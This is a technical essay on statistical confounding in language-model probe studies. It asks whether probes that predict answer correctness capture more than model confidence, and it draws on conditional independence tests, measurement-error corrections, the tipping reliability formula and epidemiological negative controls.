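All these methods test whether P and Y are independent given C. Shah and Peters prove that no such test works in general when C is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which P and Y are independent given C, it will also detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. The theorem also covers yes-or-no labels such as correctness, because only C needs to be continuous.

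Suppose, artificially, that the seventh decimal of the confidence score C determined both the probe score P and correctness Y. Given the exact value of C, P and Y would be fixed and therefore independent. But a researcher with a few thousand items would have too few with identical confidence to discover this, and P and Y would look associated among items of almost equal confidence. A test that avoids false positives in every such case therefore cannot detect a real association between P and Y given C.

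Nobody expects confidence to work like this, and ruling it out makes testing possible. Researchers usually do so by assuming smoothness, which means that items with nearly equal confidence have nearly the same distribution of probe scores and nearly the same chance of being right. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) show in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* when a test based on bins is valid under this assumption. The researcher calculates the association between P and Y within bins, then repeatedly shuffles the probe scores among the items of each bin and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an association at least as strong as the original.

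Shuffling within coarse bins does not remove the confounding left inside them. In the running example with five bins and 10,000 items, the leftover correlation of 0.13 is 13 times the standard deviation of the shuffled results, so the test would reject independence for a probe that tracks only confidence. Kim and colleagues point out that a larger sample can make false alarms harder to control, because differences inside the bins become easier to detect. They also prove that their limits on bin width are tight by constructing a test whose false-alarm rate approaches 100% when the bins are too wide.

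Bins must therefore become finer as the test set grows. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) calculate in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that, for smooth relations and statistics that add up results over bins, it is enough for the number of bins to grow faster than n to the power 2/5, where n is the size of the test set. At that rate, a test set a hundred times larger needs more than six times as many bins. The rate doesn't give the right number of bins for a particular test set, which depends on how steeply the probe score and correctness change with confidence.

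Chen and colleagues also study the smallest possible bins, which are pairs of neighbours after sorting by confidence. These bins lose some statistical power, but the loss is limited. When the confounder adds to each variable separately and the association is weak, bins of m items have a signal-to-noise ratio √((m − 1)/m) times that of the best possible test. This factor is 0.71 for pairs, equivalent to losing half of the items, and 0.95 for bins of ten. The loss is usually acceptable in large test sets, where coarse bins are most misleading. For a given number of bins, equal sizes give the most power. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues propose shuffling within fine bins but calculating the association over coarser ones.

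Coarse bins are sometimes enough. Chen and colleagues' bound on extra false alarms multiplies how much the probe score's distribution varies within a bin by how much correctness varies there. If either hardly changes with confidence, wide bins do little harm. The formula for the leftover correlation gives a similar result when confounding is weak. With a and b both at 0.3, five bins leave a correlation of only 0.01. Coarse bins can also be enough when the signal is much larger than the leftover correlation the formula predicts.

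Binning loses no information about the score when the score takes few values and each value has its own bin. Shah and Peters note that their theorem no longer applies in this case, because a researcher can test for independence separately at each value. If the score consists of ten confidence phrases, with enough answers for each, a permutation test that controls for the phrase is exact. But the model may still be surer of some answers it labels "Almost certain" than of others, and changing the bins cannot recover that difference because the score doesn't record it.

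## When the confidence score is an imperfect measure

Answers with exactly the same confidence score C do not all have the same internal confidence U, because other things, such as the number of acceptable wordings, also affect the score. Among these answers, a probe that picks up only U will still rank answers by U, and the higher-U answers will be right more often. Finer bins cannot remove these differences in U, even with unlimited data.

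### How much an unreliable score leaves

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from what the score is meant to measure; the rest is error. If a confidence score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with U is √0.8, or about 0.89. The formula for the correlation left after binning also applies to an unreliable score if L is the score's reliability. If the error is unrelated to the probe score P and correctness Y, it lowers the confidence score's correlations with them to a√L and b√L, and substituting these into the partial correlation formula gives the same expression.

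In the running example, internal confidence (U) correlates 0.9 with the probe score (P) and 0.6 with correctness (Y), and the probe has no other information about correctness. If the confidence score (C) has a reliability of 0.8, adjusting for it exactly still leaves a correlation of 0.22 between P and Y. Adjusting for it with five bins leaves 0.27, because the bins capture 90% of the variance in C and therefore only 72% of the variance in U.

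| Reliability of C | Correlation left by exact adjustment | Correlation left by five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

Even with exact adjustment, the confidence score needs a reliability of about 0.965 to bring the leftover correlation below 0.05. Using a more reliable score can reduce confounding more than adjusting more finely. For example, five bins on a score with a reliability of 0.95 leave less confounding than exact adjustment on a score with a reliability of 0.8.

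When confounding is weak, a much less reliable confidence score is good enough. If a and b are both 0.3, a reliability of two-thirds leaves a correlation of only 0.03. Lee and Burstyn (2016), in *Identification of confounder in epidemiologic data contaminated by measurement error in covariates*, use the example of a study of blood mercury and depression, with fish consumption as the suspected confounder. In their simulations, adjusting for fish consumption correctly removed the association about 80% of the time if the error variance was at most half the true variance, which is a reliability of at least two-thirds. Before collecting data, probe researchers could run the same kind of simulation by generating a probe that tracks only confidence and checking how often their planned analysis would wrongly indicate that the probe tracks something else.

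### Why false positives become more common in large samples

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem by simulating 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting instead for ratings of how hot each day felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33 (p < 0.001). When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the association remained significant after adjustment for the ratings in 92% of runs.

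They also calculated how often this mistake would happen in studies of different sizes. In every row of the table below, the confounder fully explains the association, so a sound test would give a false positive 5% of the time. The predictor and the confounder have the same reliability.

| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with predictor and outcome | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
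|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate is highest in the largest studies, even though their confounding is the weakest. As with coarse bins, a larger sample makes the leftover correlation easier to detect without shrinking it. In the bottom row, at a reliability of 0.4, the leftover correlation is only about 0.015. Leftover correlations in probe studies can be much larger, such as the 0.22 in the running example.

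Reporting an effect size with an interval doesn't solve the problem, because the interval can be centered on the wrong value. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, with 100 observations and strong confounding, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the average estimate was 0.22 and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40.

In their calculations, the false-positive rate is highest at moderate reliability, usually between 0.3 and 0.7. It falls when reliability is very low because both the predictor and the control are then so noisy that a study detects few effects of any kind. In probe research, however, choosing a worse confidence score adds noise only to the control. The probe's score stays the same, so a false positive usually becomes more likely.

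Westfall and Yarkoni also examine the argument that two measures must reflect different things because each predicts the outcome after adjustment for the other. If both measure the same thing with a reliability of 0.8, and that thing correlates 0.5 with the outcome, this argument leads to the wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time with 300 observations. A regression in which the probe and the confidence score are both significant is therefore weak evidence that they measure different states.

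The other argument is that a new measure is better because it stays significant in a joint regression while the old one does not. This comparison doesn't test the difference between the two measures, and its error rate can reach 50% to 65%. A researcher who wants to show that a probe predicts better than a confidence score should directly test the difference between them.

### Independent effects in epidemiology

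Epidemiologists met the same problem in studies that reported "independent" risk factors, which still predict disease after adjustment for other factors. Davey Smith and Phillips (1992), in *Confounding in epidemiological studies*, give the example of blood pressure and stroke. Blood pressure varies, so a single reading is an imprecise measure of a person's usual level. People with high blood pressure often develop a thickened heart muscle, which therefore provides information about their usual blood pressure that a single reading doesn't capture. The thickening may then predict stroke after adjustment for the reading, even if it has no effect on stroke risk itself. Similarly, a probe could add predictive information to a confidence score because it is a second, sometimes better, measurement of the same internal state.

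An analysis can also fail to show which of two correlated factors matters. In the 1980s, researchers disagreed over whether HDL cholesterol protected against heart disease or triglycerides, another type of blood fat, caused it. In *Correlation without a cause*, Davey Smith and Phillips (2020) revisit their 1991 paper, which suggested that conventional studies were unlikely to resolve the question. The two measures were highly correlated, and plausible amounts of measurement error could determine which one appeared to matter.

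Adjusting for an imperfect measure usually still helps. The biostatisticians Elizabeth Ogburn and Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2012 that the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted estimate and the true one if the confounder is binary, its measurement error is unrelated to exposure and outcome, and it affects the outcome in the same direction at every level of the exposure. In 2013 they extended the result to confounders with several ordered levels, under further conditions of this kind.

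In a simulation from *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* (Greenwood, Gilthorpe and Cade, 2006), the true effect of the exposure was 1, and ignoring the confounder would give 1.5. Adjusting for the confounder gave 1.29 when its reliability was 0.5 and 1.46 when it was 0.1. When the confounder acted in the opposite direction, the unadjusted estimate would be 0.5, and adjustment at the same reliabilities gave 0.72 and 0.54. Measurement error can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

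If confidence inflates a probe's association with correctness and the conditions hold, the adjusted association is an upper limit on what the probe adds, and the true value may be zero. The conditions can fail on misconception questions, where higher confidence might go with more right answers when the probe score is high but more wrong answers when the score is low. Adjustment may not move the estimate closer to the truth in that case.

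If an association weakens a lot after adjustment for a poor measure of a confounder, that suggests a better measure would weaken it further. Davey Smith and Phillips make this point about exercise and diabetes. Adjusting for body mass index noticeably weakened that association, even though height and weight were self-reported.

### One probe under several confidence controls

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) shows how much a probe's apparent signal depends on the control. The probes predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is high when that probability is low. Carmichael calls the part of the loss that confidence does not explain "decision quality", and states explicitly that the term does not mean truth or sound reasoning.

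He controls for confidence in both the training label and the test. For each token, he records the loss, the top token probability and the norm (length) of the activation vector. He fits a linear regression that predicts loss from the other two, and labels a token positive if its loss is higher than predicted. He then trains a linear probe to predict this label. To evaluate the probe on held-out text, he converts all the variables to ranks, removes the parts of the probe score and the loss that top token probability and norm predict, and correlates what remains.

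The table shows the results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters.

| Control | Correlation left | What the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | Nothing |
| Top token probability | 0.289 | That the probe only ranks tokens by this score |
| Top token probability and norm | 0.289 | That the overall size of the activations explains the rest |
| The same two plus entropy | 0.211 | That the rest is only the spread of the output probabilities |
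| A small neural network using top token probability and norm | 0.319 | That a curved relation or miscalibrated confidence explains the rest |
| Top token probability, norm and a predictor trained on the final layer | 0.140 | That the rest is only what this predictor recovers from the final layer |

Adding entropy as a control lowers the correlation by 27%, from 0.289 to 0.211. If top token probability had measured internal confidence perfectly, adding entropy would not have lowered the correlation. Entropy is also the more natural control for this label. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its entropy equals its expected loss, while top token probability is only a proxy for that loss.

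The neural network can fit almost any relation between top token probability and loss, so it is a good test of whether the linear control was too restrictive. But it cannot correct for measurement error, because it cannot recover information that top token probability lacks. It makes the same prediction for two tokens with the same top token probability and norm, even if the model is more confident about one of them.

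The final-layer control is the most demanding. The model computes its output probabilities from the final layer, so this control could in principle account for every score based on them, but it removes only what a small network learned to predict. Carmichael tried networks from 64 to 512 units wide on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the result was stable, so the network's size is probably not the limit. The remaining 0.140 could still include internal confidence that is present in the model's middle layers but that the small network does not recover from the final layer.

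Across 14 models, controlling for top token probability and norm removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% in GPT-2 to 75.8%. Also controlling for entropy would probably raise the average.

Training the probe on shuffled labels gave a correlation of 0.014, and 20 random starts gave almost identical results, at 0.282 with a standard deviation of 0.001. These checks rule out chance and an unstable probe, but a probe that measured only confidence would also pass them.

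The choice of control can matter more in some models than in others. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was 0.091 with the linear control and −0.005 with the neural network. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to count, so he would not have claimed a signal in that model with either control. A researcher with a lower threshold could have reported a small signal beyond confidence that appeared only because the control was linear.

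Carmichael's main claim is that a model's architecture and training determine whether the signal survives. In the Pythia family, whose models vary in size but were trained on similar data, three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of about 0.10, while six other configurations ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Models may also differ in how well top token probability measures their internal confidence, which would change the correlation even if the probes tracked only confidence. With the final-layer control, the correlations for the three weak runs fell to between −0.012 and 0.043, but a drop would also be expected if measurement error explained their low correlations.

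### The choice of score can decide the result

In Miglani and colleagues' code-writing experiment, the probe's AUROC was only 0.004 higher than that of token entropy, but 0.044 higher than that of a second confidence score for the same model. The model writes code by filling in hidden tokens over several passes. Token entropy comes from a pass in which the answer is visible, while the second score measures how probable the model finds the answer's tokens when the whole answer is hidden. As Miglani and colleagues note, the model has different information available in the two passes.

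A paper that reported only the second score would make the probe's lead look eleven times as large. Even the smaller lead may be overstated, because the researchers chose the probe's best layer using the same AUROC scores they report. They compare point estimates and make no claims about significance. When several confidence scores are available, the fairest comparison is with the strongest one, or with a combination fitted on separate data.

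*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* shows that the choice of confidence score matters. Models answered questions and gave their confidence, then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. In four models that do not reason at length before answering, calibrated token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, depending on the model and question set. Confidence stated as one of ten phrases had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. Binning on the phrases would therefore usually remove less of the confounding that matters for a correctness probe than binning on token probability.

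The phrases also contained information that token probability didn't capture. After removing the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit or abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. Token probability is an imperfect measure too, so some evidence about correctness could have stayed in the remainder, but then the remainder would have predicted both correctness and commitment. This test design is useful because measurement error and the alternative explanation predict different results.

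On Gemma 4 31B, the study's three confidence scores combined predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, but they were worse than a probe at predicting the later decision to commit or abstain. The probe for that decision reached an AUROC of about 0.94, which was 0.12 higher than the combined scores. The scores therefore account for how well activations predict correctness, but not for how well activations predict the decision.

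The decision probe may still be picking up only confidence. If the model decides by comparing its internal confidence with a threshold, a probe that reads internal confidence accurately will predict the decision better than any set of noisy scores. "Confidence" could also refer to two states, one related to evidence for the answer and one to readiness to stand by it. A researcher has to specify which of them is the suspected confounder before choosing a score.

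### Estimating and correcting the error

Davey Smith and Phillips recommend measuring fewer people more than once rather than as many people as possible once. Greenwood and colleagues explain that the correlation between repeated measurements equals their reliability if their errors are independent and equal in size. For example, if confidence scores for two paraphrases of each question correlate at 0.7, the estimated reliability is 0.7.

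Repeated measurements have to vary whatever causes the error. Running an identical prompt twice normally gives the same entropy, so the reliability would appear to be 1. Sampling a second set of answers shows how much semantic entropy depends on which answers came up, but not whether it depends on the wording of the question. Paraphrasing the question tests the wording, but a model may really be surer about one paraphrase than another. That difference would count as error and make the reliability look too low.

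Averaging repeated measurements raises reliability if their errors are independent. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. Westfall and Yarkoni use it to show that six survey questions with a reliability of 0.4 each produce a scale with a reliability of 0.8. To reach the reliability of 0.965 required in the running example, a researcher would have to average seven measurements with a reliability of 0.8 each, or 42 with a reliability of 0.4 each.

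Latent-variable models treat internal confidence as an unobserved variable that affects several scores, and estimate the error in each score from how the scores correlate. Researchers can then test whether the probe predicts correctness after adjusting for the unobserved variable. With three scores whose errors are independent, the reliability of the first is r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second scores, and so on. For example, if r₁₂ = 0.6, r₁₃ = 0.5 and r₂₃ = 0.45, the first score has a reliability of 0.67.

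Westfall and Yarkoni tested this approach on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires are supposed to measure three of the same traits, including extraversion. In ordinary regressions, many of 60 kinds of behaviour seemed to depend separately on each questionnaire's version of the same trait. In the latent-variable models, the two versions almost never made separate contributions.

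The correction requires more data because an unreliable score leaves more doubt about how much to adjust. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% power took about 800 observations when the confounder was measured without error. It took about 1,600 at a reliability of 0.8, and apparently tens of thousands at 0.4. For a partial correlation of 0.3, the corresponding numbers were about 80, 180 and 1,200. A small probe study with a noisy confidence score may therefore have no realistic chance of supporting its claim.

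Regression calibration is an alternative that can work when only some items have repeated measurements. Suppose a researcher paraphrases a third of the questions and measures confidence again. On those items, the researcher fits a regression that predicts the second measurement from the first and the probe score, then uses it to estimate internal confidence for every item. This estimate replaces C in the final regression. The prediction has to include the probe score because, in a linear model, an estimate from C alone would only be a rescaled version of C and would leave the probe's adjusted result unchanged.

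Greenwood and colleagues use regression calibration to estimate the effect of iron from meat on iron stores, with total food energy as the confounder. Of 2,489 women, 820 completed a second food questionnaire about five years after the first. The estimated reliability was 0.82 for iron intake and 0.61 for food energy. Correcting for error in the confounder made little difference, probably because food energy correlated only weakly with iron intake. Probe researchers can't expect the same result when a probe correlates strongly with confidence.

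### The tipping reliability

Often there is only one confidence score and no good estimate of its reliability. A researcher can still calculate how unreliable the score would have to be for confidence alone to explain the probe's signal. If P, Y and C are related only through internal confidence, then r(P,Y) = ab, r(P,C) = a√L and r(Y,C) = b√L, where L is the reliability of C. Multiplying the last two and dividing by the first leaves only L. This gives the tipping reliability:

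L* = r(P,C) × r(Y,C) / r(P,Y)

This is the same formula as for three confidence scores, with the probe score and correctness replacing two of them. Psychologists know it from Charles Spearman's one-factor model of intelligence. If the true reliability of C equals L*, confidence explains the whole association between P and Y. If the reliability is lower, confidence would produce a stronger association than the one observed. Some of the association needs another explanation only if the reliability is higher than L*.

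Suppose two probes both still have a signal after ordinary adjustment. The first probe correlates 0.54 with correctness and 0.81 with the confidence score, and the score correlates 0.54 with correctness. This probe's partial correlation is 0.21 and its tipping reliability is 0.81. The second probe correlates 0.50 with correctness and 0.40 with the confidence score, and the score correlates 0.45 with correctness. Its partial correlation is 0.39 and its tipping reliability is 0.36. If the score's reliability, estimated from paraphrases, is 0.75, confidence could explain all of the first probe's signal but not all of the second's.

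To find how much remains for a given reliability L, the researcher can correct each correlation for error in C:

r(P,Y | U) = [r(P,Y) − r(P,C) × r(Y,C)/L] / √[(1 − r(P,C)²/L) × (1 − r(Y,C)²/L)]

Assuming a reliability of 0.75, the corrected value for the second probe is 0.34, slightly less than the uncorrected 0.39. Plotting the corrected value over a range of reliabilities lets readers use their own estimate of how reliable the confidence score is.

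Westfall and Yarkoni recommend the same approach when there is only one measure. They varied the assumed reliability of their personality scores and looked for the point where the conclusion changed. The trait honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five other traits only if the scores' reliabilities were at least 0.78. The estimated reliabilities averaged 0.74, so they judged the evidence weak at best. Their threshold is for statistical significance, while L* is the point where the estimated association reaches zero. Because L* is a ratio of estimated correlations, it also needs an uncertainty interval, which researchers can get by resampling questions and recalculating L*. L* will be especially unstable when r(P,Y) is small.

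The formula allows a yes-or-no label for correctness, but it assumes that P and C each rise linearly with internal confidence on average. A score that bunches near 1 may violate this assumption, in which case the log-odds scale may be a better choice. The formula also assumes that there is a single internal confidence and that errors in C are unrelated to P and Y.

Errors that P and C share make the test too strict. If familiar wording raises both the probe score and the top-token probability, r(P,C) rises for a reason unrelated to correctness, and L* rises with it. The researcher may then attribute a real signal to confidence.

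Errors that persist when the researcher repeats the measurement are more dangerous. Suppose internal confidence accounts for 60% of a score's variance, familiarity with the topic for 25% and random noise for 15%. Paraphrases keep the topic the same, so scores from two paraphrases correlate at 0.85, even though the true reliability is 0.60. L* is 0.60 for the confidence-only probe from the running example, so a researcher who compared it with 0.85 would wrongly conclude that confidence cannot explain the signal. Correcting for a reliability of 0.85 would also leave a partial correlation of 0.28, even though the probe tracks only confidence.

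A high L* does not show that a probe tracks only confidence either, since a truth signal that also determines confidence could produce the same correlations. Results are clearest when confidence and correctness are negatively correlated, as they can be on misconception questions. If the probe score still correlates positively with both, L* is negative. Random error in C can weaken a correlation but not reverse its sign, so confidence alone could not explain the probe's success at any level of reliability.

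## Choosing negative controls for a probe

To use the tipping reliability, a researcher needs a good estimate of the confidence score's actual reliability, which is often hard to get. A negative control tests for leftover confounding without that estimate. The researcher replaces one variable with another for which a sound analysis should find no association, then repeats the analysis. If an association appears, something else is producing it and may also have produced the original result.

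### Smoking, suicide and homicide

Smokers die by suicide more often than non-smokers. *Cigarettes and Suicide* (Miller, Hemenway and Rimm, 2000) followed more than 50,000 male health professionals for eight years, during which 82 died by suicide. After adjustment for age, marital status, alcohol, exercise and other factors, the heavier smokers had 4.3 times the risk of men who had never smoked, and lighter smokers were in between. Researchers often take a risk that rises with exposure as a sign of cause and effect, but skeptics suspected unmeasured common causes such as mental illness and alcoholism.

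In 1992, George Davey Smith, Andrew Phillips and a colleague tested the link between smoking and suicide by replacing suicide with homicide as the outcome. Smoking was related to the risk of being murdered in much the same way. Davey Smith and Munafò (2015), in *Why Is There a Link Between Smoking and Suicide?*, cite this result as a reason to doubt that smoking has a biological effect on suicide. Smoking does not plausibly cause people to be murdered, but hardship and heavy drinking could raise the risk of both suicide and murder. An analysis that also links smoking to homicide is therefore weak evidence that smoking causes suicide.

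The check does not show that smoking has no effect on suicide, and researchers still disagree about whether it does. *Examining the effect of smoking on suicidal ideation and attempts* found that people who had started smoking had about twice the odds of a suicide attempt, but an analysis of genetic variants linked to smoking, a method less open to confounding, did not support a causal effect. A Finnish twin study, *Prospective association between tobacco smoking and death by suicide*, found that smokers had 2.6 times the hazard of suicide and lists its tight control for confounders as a strength.

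Randomised trials have settled a similar case. In 1991 a review of observational studies concluded that hormone replacement therapy halved the risk of coronary heart disease. Davey Smith and Ebrahim (2002), in *Data dredging, bias, or confounding*, recall that Diana Petitti had already objected that the therapy seemed to protect women just as well against accidental and violent death. When trials assigned the therapy at random, the protection against heart disease disappeared (pooled odds ratio 1.11, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.30).

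### Two conditions, and what they mean for a probe

Marc Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010. A negative-control outcome replaces the original outcome, as homicide replaced suicide, and a negative-control exposure replaces the original exposure. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that Lipsitch's group set two conditions for both kinds: the control must have no causal link to the variable that stays in the analysis, and it must have the same bias structure as the variable it replaces. Homicide meets the first condition because smoking does not cause it, and it meets the second to the extent that the same circumstances lead to both homicide and suicide.

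The second condition cannot be tested, and researchers often neglect it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% did not specify which bias the control was meant to detect. Bots and colleagues recommend listing the common causes first, ideally in a diagram, and deciding before the analysis which direction the bias should take and what will count as a null result.

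A probe score does not affect correctness, so for probes the first condition becomes that the named property must not be able to explain an association with the control. A negative-control outcome is then a label that internal confidence predicts but that the named property does not predict once confidence is held fixed. A negative-control exposure is a substitute for the probe score that cannot encode the named property but is similarly related to confidence.

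| Control | What it replaces | What it shares with the original | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model repeats its answer when the question is reworded | Correctness | Internal confidence | The probe predicts repetition about as well as correctness |
| Probe trained to predict confidence | Probe score | Internal confidence | It predicts correctness about as well as the original probe |
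| Classifier that reads only the text | Probe score | Topic, wording, difficulty | The same |
| Probe on another model's activations | Probe score | Topic, wording, difficulty | The same |
| Random labels | Correctness | Nothing related to confidence | None |

All of these comparisons come after adjustment for the confidence score.

For the first control, a researcher asks each question again in different words and records whether the model gives the same answer. A confident model will usually repeat its answer whether it is right or wrong. Suppose repetition and correctness each correlate 0.6 with internal confidence, and the confidence score has a reliability of 0.8. The confidence-only probe from the running example then has an adjusted correlation of 0.22 with both correctness and repetition. Because the two correlations are equal, the result counts against the claim that the probe tracks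 correctness beyond confidence.

Now suppose a probe correlates 0.5 with internal confidence and 0.5 with correctness, when confidence alone would produce a correlation of only 0.30 with correctness. Its adjusted correlation is 0.34 with correctness but only 0.08 with repetition, the negative control. This supports the claim that the probe tracks correctness beyond confidence, although the remaining correlation with repetition shows that confounding still inflates the result a little.

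Right answers may be more stable for reasons other than confidence, which would violate the first condition. Epidemiologists sometimes avoid this kind of problem by measuring the outcome when the exposure cannot affect it. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in which vaccinated older people had fewer hospitalizations even before the flu season. A probe researcher can similarly run the control among wrong answers only, where correctness does not vary and so cannot explain why the probe predicts repetition. The confidence-only probe would still have an adjusted correlation of about 0.20.

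A negative control will come out null however much confounding remains in the main result if its label is generated from the confidence score itself, for example by marking each item positive with a probability equal to its top token probability. Such a label depends on internal confidence only through the score, so adjusting for the score removes the whole association.

### What random labels test

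The best-known control in probing research is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

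A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang call this difference of 26.0 points selectivity. A small neural network reached 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar, because it could have memorised the tags for many words.

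Control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that a linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% on GPT-2 to 35.8% on a copy with random weights, evidently because the trained model makes words easier to identify.

Random labels fail the second condition because they are unrelated to confidence, so they cannot test for confounding by it. In the earlier example with two confidence levels, a probe that tracked only confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness. Its AUROC for random labels would be about 0.50, and the difference of 0.20 would look like good selectivity.

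The test is even easier to pass in most studies of correctness, where each question appears only once. Memorising a random label for one question does not help with a different question in the test set, so any probe should score near chance. The test is still useful because a higher score could reveal duplicated questions or an error in the data split.

### Classifiers that read only the text

A text-only classifier can learn which topics and wordings tend to go with right answers, without using anything the model computed. In Kirin's logic-puzzle experiment, a classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.641, and a probe on the activations scored 0.118 higher.

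*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) includes this kind of control in a test for benchmark contamination, the leak of test questions into a model's training data. The probe tries to distinguish suspect items from reference items that the model has probably not seen. It could also separate the two sets by differences in their text, so Braun trains a control classifier on features unrelated to the model's memory, including character sequences, length and punctuation, the average of the token embeddings (the vectors a model starts from), and the probabilities that a different model assigns to the text.

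The control showed that WikiMIA, a common test set for this purpose, is unsuitable. Its seen and unseen items come from different periods, and the control classifier told them apart with an accuracy of about 0.86. On two parts of the Pile, a large text collection, the seen and unseen items come from the same source, and the classifier's accuracy was about chance (0.49 to 0.52). A probe that succeeds on WikiMIA may therefore be detecting differences in topic rather than memory.

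Subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the control is harder to fit. In Braun's simulations with no contamination, the false-positive rate was 0.03 when the control had 96 features, the same number as the activations, and 0.99 when it had 1,200. The extra features made the control harder to fit on a few hundred items, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the probe appeared to have an advantage. A truth probe can likewise appear to track something beyond the text just because the text classifier was poorly trained.

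Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, so the control's accuracy cancels out. He also trains the probe to separate two halves of the reference set that differ in surface features, and subtracts this placebo result. Memory should not help with this task, because the model has presumably seen neither half. In Lipsitch's terms, the placebo label is a negative-control outcome.

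None of Braun's tests on real models established contamination, even for models whose training data deliberately included test questions 7 or 50 times. One test initially gave a p-value of 0.0075, oddly for the model with 7 repetitions rather than 50. But the placebo result varied with how the reference set was split, and its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used for the p-value. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. Researchers who compare a probe with a control should therefore include the uncertainty in both, for example by refitting both on each resample of the data.

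### Another model's activations

If the claim is that a model's internal state encodes whether its own answer is right, a probe on a different model's activations is a natural control, because those activations may reflect the question's topic and difficulty but not the first model's state.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model the same questions and trained probes on its activations at the end of the question, before it answered. To predict each model's correctness, they compared a probe on its own activations with probes on the other two models and on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search.

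On three sets of factual questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage, about 0.02 in AUROC. Gemma's activations were usually also the best predictor of the other models' correctness, so the advantage may not reflect self-knowledge. On two sets of math problems, no model's own activations had an advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this comparison could hide self-knowledge. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detected one model's knowledge would also predict the other's correctness. They tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Own-model probes now did better on the factual questions, with an average AUROC advantage across layers of 0.015 to 0.034. The paper's headline figure of about 5% expresses the advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect AUROC, not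 as a 0.05 difference. Own-model probes still had no advantage in mathematics, though one of the two mathematics sets had only 142 to 216 questions per pair of models where one was right and the other wrong.

Part of the factual advantage may come from the choice of questions. Where the models disagree, any sign that the second model knows the answer is also a sign that the first model is wrong. The second model's probe learned to treat such signs as evidence that the first model is right, because the two are usually right together in the full data. This lowers the probe's score on the disagreements. The gap is evidence that models have private information about their own correctness, but it probably overstates how much this information helps the own-model probe.

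Other studies have found little or no advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained language models to predict correctness and found that Qwen and Llama predicted each other's correctness about equally well when they could not see the answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) used probes to predict how a model's accuracy varies with the condition of an image. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the partial correlation was 0.44 using the model's own activations, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 using those of two other models. The paper concludes that the information is not particular to the model's own activations. However, the interval for the 0.09 advantage runs from −0.11 to 0.28, so the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage.

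A control model is stricter the more similar it is to the model being probed. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 models' answers to questions about language predict their own word probabilities better than they predict those of a model with nearly identical knowledge. Song found no evidence of this privileged self-access. The study used the models' written answers, but a probe researcher could apply the same idea by comparing two training runs of one model.

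A clear own-model advantage can rule out question difficulty as the whole explanation for a probe's results, but it would not show that the probe tracks something beyond confidence. The model's private confidence could produce all of the advantage, and Ashuach and colleagues include confidence in the private information they are looking for.

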